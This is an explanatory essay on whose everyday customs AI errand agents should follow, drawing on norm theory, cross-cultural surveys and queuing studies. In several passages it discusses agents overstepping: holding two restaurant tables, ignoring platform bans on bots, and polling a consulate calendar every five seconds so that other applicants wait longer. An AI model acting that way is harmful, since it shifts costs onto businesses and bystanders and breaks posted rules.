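# Whose Everyday Customs Should an AI Agent Follow When It Runs Errands?

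## What is an everyday procedure, and who has a stake in it when an AI runs an errand?

An errand agent is an AI system that deals with outsiders to carry out a practical task for its user. It might book a table, buy a present, dispute a bill or apply for a permit. The restaurants, shops and offices it deals with have their own customs, which are mostly unwritten and differ between societies. People learn these customs by living in a place. An errand agent can deal with a hotel in Osaka and a plumber in Naples within the same minute, for a user who has never visited either city, and it is not obvious whose customs it should follow.

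Suppose a user in Chicago gives an errand agent four jobs in a single message: book a dinner table in Tokyo, hire a driver for the evening, buy a rug from a dealer in Istanbul for no more than $2,000, and get an appointment at a consulate. The message gives a date and a budget but leaves out most of what the people at the other end will notice. The restaurant has tables free at six and at half past eight, and the agent could hold both until the user wakes up. The driver's booking page has an optional box for a tip. The dealer asks $1,900, which is within the budget. The agent could pay at once or offer $900, and either might be a blunder in that shop. The consulate's calendar is full, but cancelled slots reopen at odd hours, and software can reload the page all night while the other applicants sleep.

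The user gave no instructions about any of this and probably never thought of it as something to decide. The agent decides anyway, because leaving the tip box empty means not tipping.

### What errand agents do now

Consumer products can already attempt most of the Chicago errand. Meta's September announcement of its personal agent, *Introducing Muse* (2026), lists opening a browser, filling in forms, negotiating and paying with a one-time card among the agent's abilities. In mid-November, Muse also became able to phone American businesses for paying subscribers, according to Loosemore's *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026). ChatGPT finds available tables, books them and joins restaurant waitlists on Yelp, according to Komando's *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (2026). In a British trial, an agent ordered pizza and paid straight from a bank account, as TechRadar reported in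 *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*.

It is harder to say how many people hand over their errands. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* described agents as popular with programmers but not yet with the wider public. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Americans had downloaded Muse millions of times by late November. Downloads don't measure how many people use it for errands, however.

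Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it keeps a record of everything it does. Those safeguards would let the user stop an unwanted $1,900 payment. They would help less with the haggling, because a user in Chicago who reads the exchange may not know whether $900 was a reasonable opening offer or an insult.

### Scripts

A one-line request between people usually works because both sides already know the rest. The AI researcher Roger Schank called this shared knowledge a script. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, he defined a script as a chain of events that normally makes up a familiar situation, where each step makes the next possible. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea in 1977, and their standard example is a restaurant.

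Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, set out the restaurant script in full. It has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner), props, conditions for starting (the customer is hungry and has money) and four scenes. The customer enters and sits down, orders from a menu, and eats. In the last scene, the waiter brings the bill, and the customer tips the waiter, pays the cashier and leaves. Someone who knows this script and hears that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, paid and left can infer that he ate the lasagna, even though the story never mentions it. The listener fits John and the lasagna into the script and assumes the steps the story leaves out.

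That list includes the tip along with the menu, which is a problem if the diner is in Tokyo. To find out whether people share such scripts, Bower and colleagues asked students to write down what people generally do on five kinds of occasion. The 33 who wrote about a restaurant listed 730 actions in total, and only four of those were mentioned by just one student. Leaving a tip appeared on at least a quarter of the lists. This is good evidence that the participants, all Stanford undergraduates, had a common script, but it doesn't show that a diner in Tokyo would write the same list.

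Their memory experiments are more worrying because people who read stories built on scripts tended to confuse steps the text stated with steps the script only implied. Readers fill these gaps without noticing. If a language model fills gaps in a similar way, it could add a step that is customary in Chicago to a booking in Tokyo without anyone questioning it.

Schank also noted that a script belongs to a role. A restaurant owner's script for an evening differs from a diner's, and an agent that has only the diner's script will miss things the owner cares about. He added that a person who has never met a situation has no script for it and has to plan, reasoning from the goal to actions that might achieve it. For getting an object that someone else controls, Schank listed asking, giving a reason, offering a favour or a trade, threatening and stealing. These are roughly the options an agent would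 find by reasoning from the goal alone. An agent with no script for an Istanbul rug shop could plan a way to get a rug and still behave as no local buyer would.

### What makes a step a norm

A script gives the order of events. It does not explain why leaving out one step gets a shrug and leaving out another gets a scene. For that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, supplies a definition that many later researchers use. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P meet two conditions:

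- They know that R exists and applies in situations of type S.
- They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that they believe enough others follow it, and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too. For some people the expectation suffices. Others also need to believe that someone may punish or reward them.

The word "provided" makes the preference conditional. It disappears if people stop believing that others comply or that others expect compliance. A norm can therefore exist even if nobody is currently following it. It also belongs to a particular population P, so a rule may be a norm among rug dealers in Istanbul and mean nothing to rug dealers in Chicago. An errand agent, like a tourist, is not a member of P, but the dealers still expect it to follow their norms.

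Bicchieri limits the definition to situations where people's interests partly conflict but they could still gain by cooperating. Her model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about the payoff cheats whatever the other does. In the rug shop, cooperating might mean an honest quotation from the dealer and a serious offer from the buyer. People who follow a norm of fair dealing like mutual cooperation best, then mutual cheating, then cheating a cooperator, and they like cooperating with a cheat least. Two such people don't want to cheat as long as each expects the other to play fair, but one who comes to expect cheating will cheat too.

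An AI agent can collect quotations from forty dealers with almost no effort, intending to buy from one at most. If dealers learn to expect this, they have less reason to quote honestly to the next customer, who may be a person standing in the shop. This is a prediction from the model, and nobody has yet measured it in the rug trade.

The definition also explains why watching what people do is not enough. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of AI agents play a game in which each chose how much to pay into a common pot. After every round, they asked each agent privately what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. Over twenty rounds, the agents' answers to each question converged, but they agreed more about what was typical than about what was acceptable. The agents were language models playing for points, so the result is only an illustration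 when applied to human customs. Still, a record of a thousand rug sales might show that most buyers open at half the asking price without showing whether the dealers resent it.

### Five meanings of "normal procedure"

When a user tells an agent to "just do it the normal way", the phrase can mean at least five things. The distinctions below mostly follow Bicchieri, with posted rules added as a separate entry because errand agents encounter so many of them.

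- Habit: the user likes to eat at six. The user would go on doing so if everyone else switched to nine, and nobody in Tokyo has any reason to care.
- Convention: on the rug order, "4/5" means 5 April to the user and 4 May to the dealer. Each side does best by matching the other. A person who gets a convention wrong ends up with a muddle and a late rug, and seldom with anyone's disapproval.
- Social norm: dealers may expect a buyer who names a price to go through with the purchase once the dealer accepts. Keeping to this can cost the buyer money, as when a cheaper rug turns up next door, so the norm needs people's approval and disapproval behind it.
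- Posted rule: the consulate's website allows one appointment per applicant. An institution wrote the rule down and can enforce it by cancelling the booking.
- Law: the importer has to declare the rug's true value to customs. If the dealer kindly offers to put a lower figure on the invoice, the custom of the shop is no defence.

An everyday norm is an unwritten social norm that governs an ordinary situation, such as paying or waiting. The local norm is the one that people hold where the errand takes effect. In the rug example, that place is Istanbul, even though the user is in Chicago.

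The same behaviour can fall under different entries in different groups. In Bicchieri's example, casual Fridays are optional in an office, but a street gang may punish a member who wears the wrong thing. The entries can also contradict each other within one society. She describes a culture where bribing officials is illegal and many people privately condemn it, but it is still common and tolerated. An agent there will get different answers depending on whether it asks what people normally do or what they think is right.

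### Who has a stake

The user wants a table, a ride, a rug and an appointment at a decent price, but also answers for how the agent gets them. The reservation platform Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If an agent ignores that posted rule, only the user is penalized.

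The counterparty is the person, business or office that the agent deals with. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers its telephone himself every day from eleven. In November 2026 he took a call from a voice that sounded human but slightly off, and when he asked, it said it was an AI booking process. Strauss told it never to call again, as Faisal recounts. Press coverage linked the call to Muse, which had just launched in Britain, but Kowalski (2026), in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*, notes that nobody has confirmed which company's bot it was. Strauss seems to have objected more to the caller than to the booking. Other restaurants have more practical worries, because they have to match tables to staff and opening hours, and cancellations and no-shows cost them money (Business Quarter, *AI agents complicate restaurant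 booking operations*, 2026). The agent that holds two tables in Tokyo while its user sleeps has shifted a small burden from the user in Chicago to the restaurant. No one has published comprehensive figures on how common such trouble is.

Bystanders take no part in the errand but feel its effects. They include the next applicant for a consular slot and the diner who never sees a free table because software has already booked it. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, wonders whether a person "with human fingers" can still get a sought-after reservation. The user's dinner companions are also bystanders, since the agent may pass on their names and allergies. Britain's data protection regulator has reminded Meta of its duties towards people who do not use Muse.

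Institutions write the posted rules and have to keep the system running for everybody. In the Chicago errand, these are the consulate and whatever platform handles the restaurant's bookings. Banning agents would be easiest for them but might be unfair. Loosemore, writing for people who run public services, expects agents to increase the number of phone calls and asks whether letting Muse call on someone's behalf could count as a reasonable adjustment, which in British equality law is a change a service must make for a disabled person. A clerk who hangs up on every synthetic voice may be refusing service to someone who cannot use a telephone.

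The last party with a stake is the developer, which settles more of these questions than anyone else, mostly by not addressing them. A model with no information about a place still applies its default norm for every user who doesn't specify another. Meta describes Muse as an agent for "billions of people worldwide", so a small mistake about rug shops would be repeated across many users. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority talked to Meta before the British launch and obtained changes to the product's terms. It holds that existing consumer law covers personal agents, and it expects developers to explain their products' limits and let customers control how much the agent does alone, Business Quarter reports. Those duties are owed chiefly to the customer, so they do little for Strauss and even less for the next person in the queue.

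### Why the agent may never find out

A visitor who breaks a custom usually finds out within seconds. The driver waves the money away, or the people in the queue start to mutter. Bicchieri observes that anyone who has lived abroad knows how slow it is to learn local customs, particularly prohibitions. Visitors don't see the forbidden act because nobody commits it, so they learn rules like not staring at passers-by only through trial and error, which works because someone is there to react.

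A web form accepts a rude entry if the format is right, so the agent gets no sign that it has been rude. Messages give slightly more feedback. A dealer who takes a $900 offer as an insult may stop replying, and the agent then has to work out whether the dealer is offended, is busy or has sold the rug to someone else. The user, who gets a polite summary, doesn't hear about the offence either.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) gives an idea of how much an agent loses when nobody reacts to its behaviour. Small language models held short conversations with a character from one of five cultures, who would grant a request only if the model followed an unstated custom. A second model then scored the behaviour as good, neutral or bad. Models that stored lessons from earlier conversations generally followed the customs better in later ones.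 In the version where a model wrote its lessons after each conversation, it used both the transcript and the score. An agent that has just submitted a booking form has only the transcript.

People also have fewer reasons to follow norms in private, and better feedback alone would not change that. Bicchieri gives three reasons why people comply with norms: they fear punishment, want to please, or accept that what others expect of them is reasonable. The first two weaken when nobody can see who did what, and only the third still holds. An agent reloading a consulate's calendar at three in the morning has about as much privacy as an applicant can get, so any restraint it shows there has to come from its developer or its user.

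A phone call brings a human listener back into the exchange, and Strauss corrected the bot plainly. By Faisal's account, he found this unsatisfying because the bot would not argue back. He also had no obvious way to tell whether his instruction would still apply after the call, or reach the next agent that called for a table.

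## How much do everyday norms differ between and within societies?

The largest survey of ordinary public behaviour found that customs are more alike than different across societies. This suggests that an errand agent could use its default norm in many places rather than learn each place's customs from scratch. However, the survey covers little of what happens on an errand, and a national average can mislead an agent that is dealing with one shop.

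### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

Between July 2023 and May 2024, researchers on the Global Study of Everyday Norms asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do ordinary things in ordinary places (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*). They combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours were talking, eating, resting, laughing, crying, singing, arguing, cursing, shouting in anger, kissing, flirting, bargaining, reading a newspaper, using a mobile phone and listening to music on headphones. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a park, a pavement, a bus, a cinema and a party. The scenarios ranged from common ones, such as talking on a bus, to unlikely ones, such as flirting at a funeral.

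Respondents used a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5. The scale has no neutral answer, and an average below zero means people lean towards disapproval. Each person rated a random selection of scenarios, and a typical average for one scenario in one society is based on about 54 ratings.

People everywhere ranked the scenarios in a similar order, from most to least acceptable. Study co-leader Kimmo Eriksson says in Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* that people all over the world object to headphones at a funeral and accept them on the street. Average ratings range across most of the scale from one scenario to another, but differ much less between societies for any single scenario.

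The figures in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) imply that the standard deviation between societies on a typical scenario is roughly 0.6 points. About a fifth of the variance between societies is noise from the limited number of respondents. The paper compares the survey with estimates by language models, which made societies look less than half as different as they are.

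### Why some societies are stricter

The researchers explain much of the variation by which moral concerns people put first when those concerns conflict. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement, to distinguish concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that hold a group together (loyalty, authority and purity). Respondents answered nine dilemmas that set one kind of concern against the other, such as a choice between causing someone pain and being disloyal to kin. Society scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where respondents gave the most weight to the group, to 1.3 in Sweden, where they gave the most weight to the individual.

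The survey also asked whether someone who disapproved of each act would mainly object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Respondents generally thought that kissing in a job interview was vulgar, laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema made no sense. When the researchers split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the two halves agreed closely on which acts were vulgar (a correlation of 0.96) and which were inconsiderate (0.92), but differed in how much weight they gave each complaint.

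A one-point higher score on the moral scale went with ratings that were 0.28 points more permissive on average, or about 0.9 points over the whole distance from Ethiopia to Sweden. But people in the more individual-minded societies were more tolerant of vulgar acts and stricter about inconsiderate ones. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' own account of the project, gives the example that societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema have looser norms about laughing in the park. An agent that treats a country as relaxed about everything would therefore expect tolerance for some behavior that people there judge more strictly.

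The same group reports an even better result for a later model in *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026). The model predicts 88% of the variance in all 150 norms across the 90 societies. It combines how much concern an act raises overall, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that type. Much of the 88% may come from the overall level of concern, since most of the variance is between scenarios and societies largely agree on those differences. The figure doesn't show how well the model would predict a disagreement between Turkey and the United States.

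### Twenty years of change

An earlier survey, run between 2000 and 2003, included twelve of the same behaviours in the same ten situations. The main comparison covers 22 societies that took part in both surveys.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 41% |
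| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Most of these shifts are small on a scale five points wide, and the overall move towards permissiveness that gives the paper its title is only 0.03 points. The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar acts as societies grew more individualistic. They found the opposite, although ratings for cursing rose slightly. They suggested afterwards that people may have become more careful about offending others.

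Bargaining is the behaviour in the table that matters most for errands. Its average acceptance did not change, but acceptance rose in some societies and fell in others, and the standard deviation of the change was 0.36 points. An agent that relied on an old guide could overestimate or underestimate how acceptable bargaining is now.

### Alike or different?

Eriksson and his co-authors stress the similarities between societies. They conclude that someone who moves abroad and wonders whether a mundane act is acceptable will probably get much the same answer as at home. An agent can therefore assume that people in both Osaka and Naples dislike being shouted at, and it doesn't need local research to know not to curse in a job interview.

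The comparison between scenarios and societies depends partly on which scenarios are chosen, though. Scenarios that range from talking at a party to cursing at a funeral will show large differences in any country, but societies would look further apart if the list included only acts that people argue about.

Small differences also matter more near the middle of the scale. Suppose an act averages +0.3 in one society and −0.3 in another. The gap is only 0.6 points, or about one standard deviation, but people in the first society lean towards accepting the act and people in the second lean towards objecting. An errand usually involves one or two important acts and one counterparty, so agreement about other acts won't help if the agent gets these wrong. For errands, the remaining differences therefore deserve more attention than the worldwide agreement, even though that agreement is real.

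### Tight and loose societies

The ratings record which acts people accept. Societies also differ in how strictly they hold people to their norms in general. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) calls a society tight if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weaker norms and more tolerance. Its survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, conducted between 2000 and 2003, also supplied the older ratings in the Global Study's comparison.

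Respondents judged six statements about their country, such as whether others "will strongly disapprove" of inappropriate behaviour. Scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with an average of 6.5 and higher scores indicating tighter norms. The United States scored 5.1, Japan 8.6, Turkey 9.2 and Norway 9.5. Respondents in tighter nations also tended to accept fewer behaviours across everyday situations (a correlation of 0.55).

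Gelfand and colleagues trace tightness to past threats. They argue that people who had to coordinate to survive war, disaster or crowding needed strong norms and punished those who broke them. After allowing for national wealth, they found that tightness correlated with population density in the year 1500 (0.77), natural disasters (0.47) and threats from neighbouring states (0.41). The correlations cover a few dozen nations at most, and the researchers accept that influence probably runs in both directions.

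A tightness score gives an agent some idea of how much a mistake might matter, but not of which actions would be mistakes. Japan and Turkey have similar scores, and an agent couldn't tell from them whether a Tokyo waiter wants a tip or an Istanbul dealer wants a counter-offer. The scores also become outdated. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling compared results on the same six statements two decades apart and found a correlation of 0.71 across 26 societies, so the ranking may have changed a fair amount.

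### What people do when someone breaks a norm

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) gives little reason to expect that a visitor to a tight society will soon hear about a mistake. The researchers showed 22,863 people ten scenarios, including someone sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library and taking too much from a shared resource. For each, respondents rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender in future or do nothing.

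On a scale from 0 to 5, doing nothing averaged 2.67, an angry remark 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoidance 2.02. Respondents preferred doing nothing in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. In every country, the more inappropriate people judged an act to be, the less willing they were to let it pass.

Tightness had almost no relation to approval of angry remarks (−0.05), although people in tighter countries approved more of physical confrontation (0.50). In countries with higher median incomes, people approved more of gossip (0.58) and less of physical confrontation (−0.67). People in less individualistic countries approved more of angry remarks, and a smaller study is consistent with this. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 398 people in Britain, Spain and China, and found that the Chinese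 participants judged uncivil people more harshly and did more to control them than the British did.

An errand agent may not learn that it has offended someone, because people who do nothing or gossip don't tell the offender. A dealer who says nothing about a low offer may still have taken offence, and may tell other dealers about it. The agent should not treat silence as approval, especially where people consider silence the polite response. However, the scenarios in the 57-society study mostly put respondents in the position of onlookers. A seller has other options, such as refusing the sale or raising the price, which the study did not cover.

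### What a national average leaves out

An agent that knows someone's country can infer little about that person's answers. In Gelfand's survey, differences between nations accounted for about 13% of the variance in individual answers about tightness and 31% of the variance in ratings of behaviour in everyday situations. The rest was variation within nations, some of it measurement error. Averages over about 200 people are still reliable enough to rank countries, but they don't reliably predict how one dealer would answer.

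Regional differences are harder to see in these data because most of the samples came from one or a few cities. All 195 Turkish respondents in the tightness survey were in Istanbul, which suits the rug errand. The American score comes from 199 people in and around Washington, so it may not fit the user in Chicago. The French score comes from 111 people who answered in English. India has a single score, 11.0, for four cities as far apart as Chandigarh and Coimbatore. The researchers separated a few samples by history. The former East Germany scored 7.5 and the former West 6.5, a gap as large as the one between Portugal and Italy. Hong Kong scored 6.3, compared with 7.9 for the Chinese sample from Beijing.

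Students also made up 70% of respondents in the average society of the Global Study, and the average respondent was in their late twenties. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for all respondents, but a high correlation is expected when most respondents are students. Comparisons with nationally representative surveys are better evidence that the samples reflect their countries. The study's country averages correlated with those surveys at 0.85 for belief in God and at 0.73 for views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Those are values, however, and nobody has run the same check on the everyday norms.

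In the 57-society study, students and non-students in the same country gave similar answers, as did people in different cities. The differences between countries were much larger. But the researchers recruited in cities with universities and say they could not capture differences between urban and rural areas or between social classes. A country's average is also weak evidence of what a sixty-year-old rug dealer expects, because students dominate it and most respondents were born long after the dealer learned the trade.

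### From buses and libraries to errands

The Global Study's list of behaviours does not include tipping or queuing. It includes bargaining, but none of the ten situations is a shop, a market or a public office. Respondents rated bargaining in places such as a library or a bus, and someone who finds it inappropriate there may still bargain regularly when shopping. The restaurant scenarios cover eating, talking and kissing, but not paying the bill.

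The survey questions also differ from the one an agent has to answer. By Bicchieri's definition, a social norm depends on what people believe others do and expect. The researchers asked respondents what they themselves considered appropriate and, separately, how common each act was. Neither answer shows what a dealer expects of a foreign buyer, or whether the dealer would excuse a stranger for not knowing. The respondents also didn't judge any acts performed by software. A restaurant owner might resent a question about the menu from a machine even if they would accept it from a diner.

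The moral explanation might partly apply to errands. If people see an unused reservation as inconsiderate, the theory predicts stronger objections in more individualistic societies, which would be worth testing. But the researchers warn that their list of three concerns is incomplete, and that authority and loyalty probably matter in hierarchical settings. A government office is such a setting, so the theory is probably least reliable when the agent deals with an official.

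Many errands also involve deciding on an amount. Even with a perfect rating of how acceptable bargaining is in Istanbul, the agent would not know whether $900 is a reasonable first offer for a $1,900 rug.

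## Who goes first, and what does queuing fairly mean for an AI agent?

People queue to settle who gets served first when several of them want the same thing at once. The usual rule is first come, first served, but people also have to know whether a friend can hold a place, how long someone can step out for, and who should speak up when a stranger pushes in. An errand agent runs into these questions when it waits on hold, joins a waitlist or watches the consulate's calendar, and it can't see what everyone else is doing.

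### The queue as a social system

In *Queue Culture* (1969), the psychologist Leon Mann described overnight queues for football tickets in Melbourne as miniature social systems. Groups waited in shifts, so some members could leave while others kept their places. People who came alone marked their spot with a box or a folding chair, and their neighbours respected the marker if the owner came back within two or three hours. People could take these breaks but still had to earn their places by waiting.

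Another psychologist, Stanley Milgram, tested what happens when someone breaks the main rule. For a study published in 1986, his assistants pushed into 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, faced forward, and left after a minute, or sooner if somebody objected.

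People in the queue reacted only about half the time, even counting dirty looks. They physically removed the intruder in 10% of cases. When two intruders pushed in together, objections rose to 91%. When two of Milgram's assistants were already standing between the intruder and the next real customer, objections fell to 5%. The customers further back lost as much time as before, so they seem to have relied on whoever stood directly behind the intruder to object. Milgram thought people had sensible reasons to keep quiet, since anyone who steps out to argue may lose their own place and a fight delays everybody.

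However, people can resent an intrusion even when they lose nothing by it. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked 238 fans in Philadelphia and 206 in Atlanta, who were waiting overnight for good floor spots at the band's concerts, how they would react to various intrusions. Fans said they would be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as ahead of them, according to Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*. They minded a stranger more than a "friend" whose place others had saved, and they expected to be angrier the longer they had waited. The fans were responding to imagined cases, whereas Milgram recorded what people did. The two results are consistent if queue-jumping annoys many people but few of them say so.

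Oberholzer-Gee (2006), in *A Market for Time Fairness and Efficiency in Waiting Lines*, offered randomly chosen people in queues up to $10 to let a stranger go ahead of them. The higher the offer, the more likely they were to agree. But according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Market for Time* (2003), a majority let the stranger in and only a small minority took the money. People may have read a high offer mainly as a sign that the stranger was in a hurry. Oberholzer-Gee also found that they felt obliged not to profit from a shortage. An agent that saw only the offers and acceptances would conclude that places in a queue are for sale, but most people in this experiment would have disagreed.

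### Other ways to decide who goes first

A crowd with no visible line may still have a strict order. Some bakeries hand out numbers. In some Spanish and Cuban shops, a newcomer asks who is last and then only has to watch that person. Many offices serve older, pregnant or disabled people before others, and hospital emergency departments treat the most urgent cases first.

First come, first served also has an economic drawback, because it ignores how much each person's time is worth to them. Deck, Kimbrough and Mongrain (2014), in *Paying for Express Checkout*, give the example of a bakery where one customer is late for a meeting and another is on holiday. Letting the baker choose whom to serve first would be more efficient, but Deck and his colleagues doubt customers would accept it, even though few people object to hospital triage.

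Some businesses sell priority instead. Deck and colleagues mention theme-park passes, queue-skipping at the Empire State Building for nearly double the usual price, and California toll lanes that cost between $1.20 and $10 depending on traffic. *Paid Priority in Service Systems Theory and Experiments* adds Chicago's Willis Tower and describes such schemes as increasingly common and often controversial. These schemes don't always hurt people who refuse to pay. In laboratory markets run by Deck and colleagues, a shop's paid express checkout led its competitor to lower prices for patient shoppers, and customers were better off overall.

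An agent can buy a fast-track pass without jumping the queue because the institution has made payment part of its procedure, whereas slipping cash to the clerk is bribery. The user should still decide whether to buy the pass.

Advice about whole countries is harder to rely on. Elliott Weiss, a professor at the Darden School of Business, and three colleagues wrote an article based on years of travel and research. The school's summary of it describes Britain, Japan and the United States as strict about queues, and reports that people in Israel have a saying that "the shy always lose". It also reports that Emiratis in the United Arab Emirates often walk to the front and that other customers accept this. These observations are not measurements, but they might help an agent decide what to check.

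The summary's evidence for American strictness also shows how easily a number can become a national stereotype. It reports that New Yorkers reacted angrily to Milgram's intruders nearly half the time. Someone could use the same result to call them easy-going, because people in the other queues did nothing. To compare countries, researchers would need to cut into similar queues in Tel Aviv and Tokyo in the same way.

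The layout of a place may matter as much as its country. Disney built queue lanes in China only one person wide, so visitors could not pass each other. A person who pushes forward in a crowd at a bus stop may wait quietly in such a lane, and an agent that knew only the person's nationality would miss the difference.

### When people accept cutting in

Customers sometimes let others go first without management stepping in. *Cutting in Line*, a mathematical study of queues, notes that some bank customers try to get ahead by explaining why they are in a hurry. In other queues, people aggressively refuse such requests. The study works out when customers would tolerate them even with nobody in charge of the queue.

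In 2020, researchers asked Americans and other users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to judge 25 cases of cutting in line. They kept the answers of the 301 people who passed attention checks. Each participant imagined waiting at a deli, an airport security check or a single toilet. In one deli case, a customer wants to ask the cashier for a new spoon without waiting again. Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable and estimated how it would affect the person doing it and everyone else.

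People did not reject all cutting in line, but they also did not accept it whenever the person wanted something other than the main service, such as a spoon instead of a sandwich. They disagreed more about some cases than others, and they judged cutting at the airport differently from cutting in the other two places. Of the estimates they gave, the one most closely tied to their verdicts was what would happen if this kind of cutting were always allowed. How much the person cutting in would benefit made no clear difference.

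Psychologists call this way of thinking universalization. It means considering what would happen if everyone felt at liberty to do the same thing, which is different from everyone doing it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but there is no harm in everyone being free to become one, because few people want to.

In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether people reason this way without being prompted. They made 39 short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and carry it to a bucket. In each video, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. One group of 49 participants rated how morally acceptable this was, from −50 to 50. Another 50 estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt free to leave the line.

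The researchers also simulated that second situation on each map. They let every character take the shortest route to the water, blocked by the others where paths crossed, and calculated:

universalizability = average of (T_line − T_free) ÷ L

T_line is the total time all eight characters need if they stay in line, and T_free is the total if everyone is free to leave. L is the time the last character needs in the orderly line, and it makes easy and difficult maps comparable. The score is positive when the group does better without the line, as it might on a map with several ponds, and negative when the characters get in each other's way.

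One map had a single well at the end of a narrow path. A character who cut in ahead of the others reduced the group's total time and harmed the rest only slightly, but participants still judged cutting in wrong. The path would have jammed if everyone had tried it.

Across all the maps, a statistical model based on the actual outcomes and the universalizability score had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgments. Without universalizability, the correlation was 0.84, so considering "what if everyone did that?" improved the predictions, but the actual outcomes of cutting already predicted most of the pattern. Participants also cared about how many places other characters lost, separately from how much time they lost. Universalizability helped predict the individual judgments of 64% of participants, and every participant accepted leaving the line in at least one video.

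All but one person in each of the two groups had grown up in the United States. Milgram's queues and the U2 concerts were American too, and the Mechanical Turk study did not record where its participants came from. Kwon and colleagues call for research in other cultures. Until then, an agent has better grounds for using this test with Americans than with people waiting at a ministry in Cairo. The test's outcome can also vary by place. Where people already wait in a loose crowd, one more person moving forward might change very little.

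### Does checking every five seconds jump the queue?

The Chicago user's consulate has no free appointments, but people cancel. Suppose 100 applicants want the next free slot, and each checks the calendar twice a day at random times, so somebody checks about every seven minutes. Five slots open each day, and whoever sees one first takes it. Each applicant has a 1% chance of getting the next slot, and if nobody else joins, the average wait is about ten days.

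Now one user's agent checks every five seconds. It will beat all the human applicants to the next slot more than 99% of the time, so the user will probably have an appointment in about five hours instead of ten days. The consulate hasn't added any slots, so everyone who would have got an appointment before this user now waits for one more cancellation, or about five hours. That affects about 50 people on average, and their lost time adds up to the ten days the user gained. A person who steps from the middle of a line to the front has the same effect.

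The obvious defence of an agent that keeps checking a consulate's calendar for appointments is that there was no line to jump. The consulate gives each slot to whoever looks at the right moment, so an applicant who has been trying since March has no better claim than one who started yesterday. An applicant who sets an alarm for three in the morning to check has done nothing wrong, and an agent just checks more often.

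But the calendar gave people roughly equal chances only because nobody could check it every five seconds, so the consulate never needed a rule against doing so. If all 100 applicants used such agents, each would be back to a 1% chance and an average wait of ten days, while the website would handle 1.7 million checks a day instead of 200. Anyone without an agent would almost never see a free slot until the others had finished. Applicants would gain nothing if everyone checked this often, so rapid checking fails the universalization test here.

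Watching for cancelled appointments could be fair if the slots would otherwise go unused. If someone cancels a nine o'clock consulate appointment at three in the morning and no other applicant checks in time, an agent that takes it doesn't delay anyone. If everyone's agent watched for slots like these, the consulate would see more people each day. The agent wouldn't need to check every five seconds to find them.

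Slowing the agent down does not solve the problem of ordinary slots. An agent that checked every ten minutes would put little strain on the website but still win about half the slots against 99 people who look twice a day. A waiting list would help much more, because speed gives no advantage when the consulate offers each cancellation to the person who has waited longest. If the consulate has a list, the agent should join it. If it has only a calendar, the agent should look for a rule on automated checking and, if it finds none, tell the user that fast checking would probably push other applicants back. A user with an urgent reason to travel can ask the consulate for an emergency appointment, so that staff can judge the reason as people in a bank queue would.

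### Waiting costs an agent almost nothing

A queue also limits demand because waiting is unpleasant. People who don't want a table badly enough to stand outside for an hour will eat elsewhere. An agent can wait on hold all afternoon while its user does something else, so this limit disappears.

That can be a benefit, especially for someone who is ill or can't take time off work. It resembles the shifts in Mann's football queues, except that the user never has to take a turn. The U2 fans' greater tolerance for saved places suggests people might accept one agent holding one place for one person, although the fans weren't asked about software.

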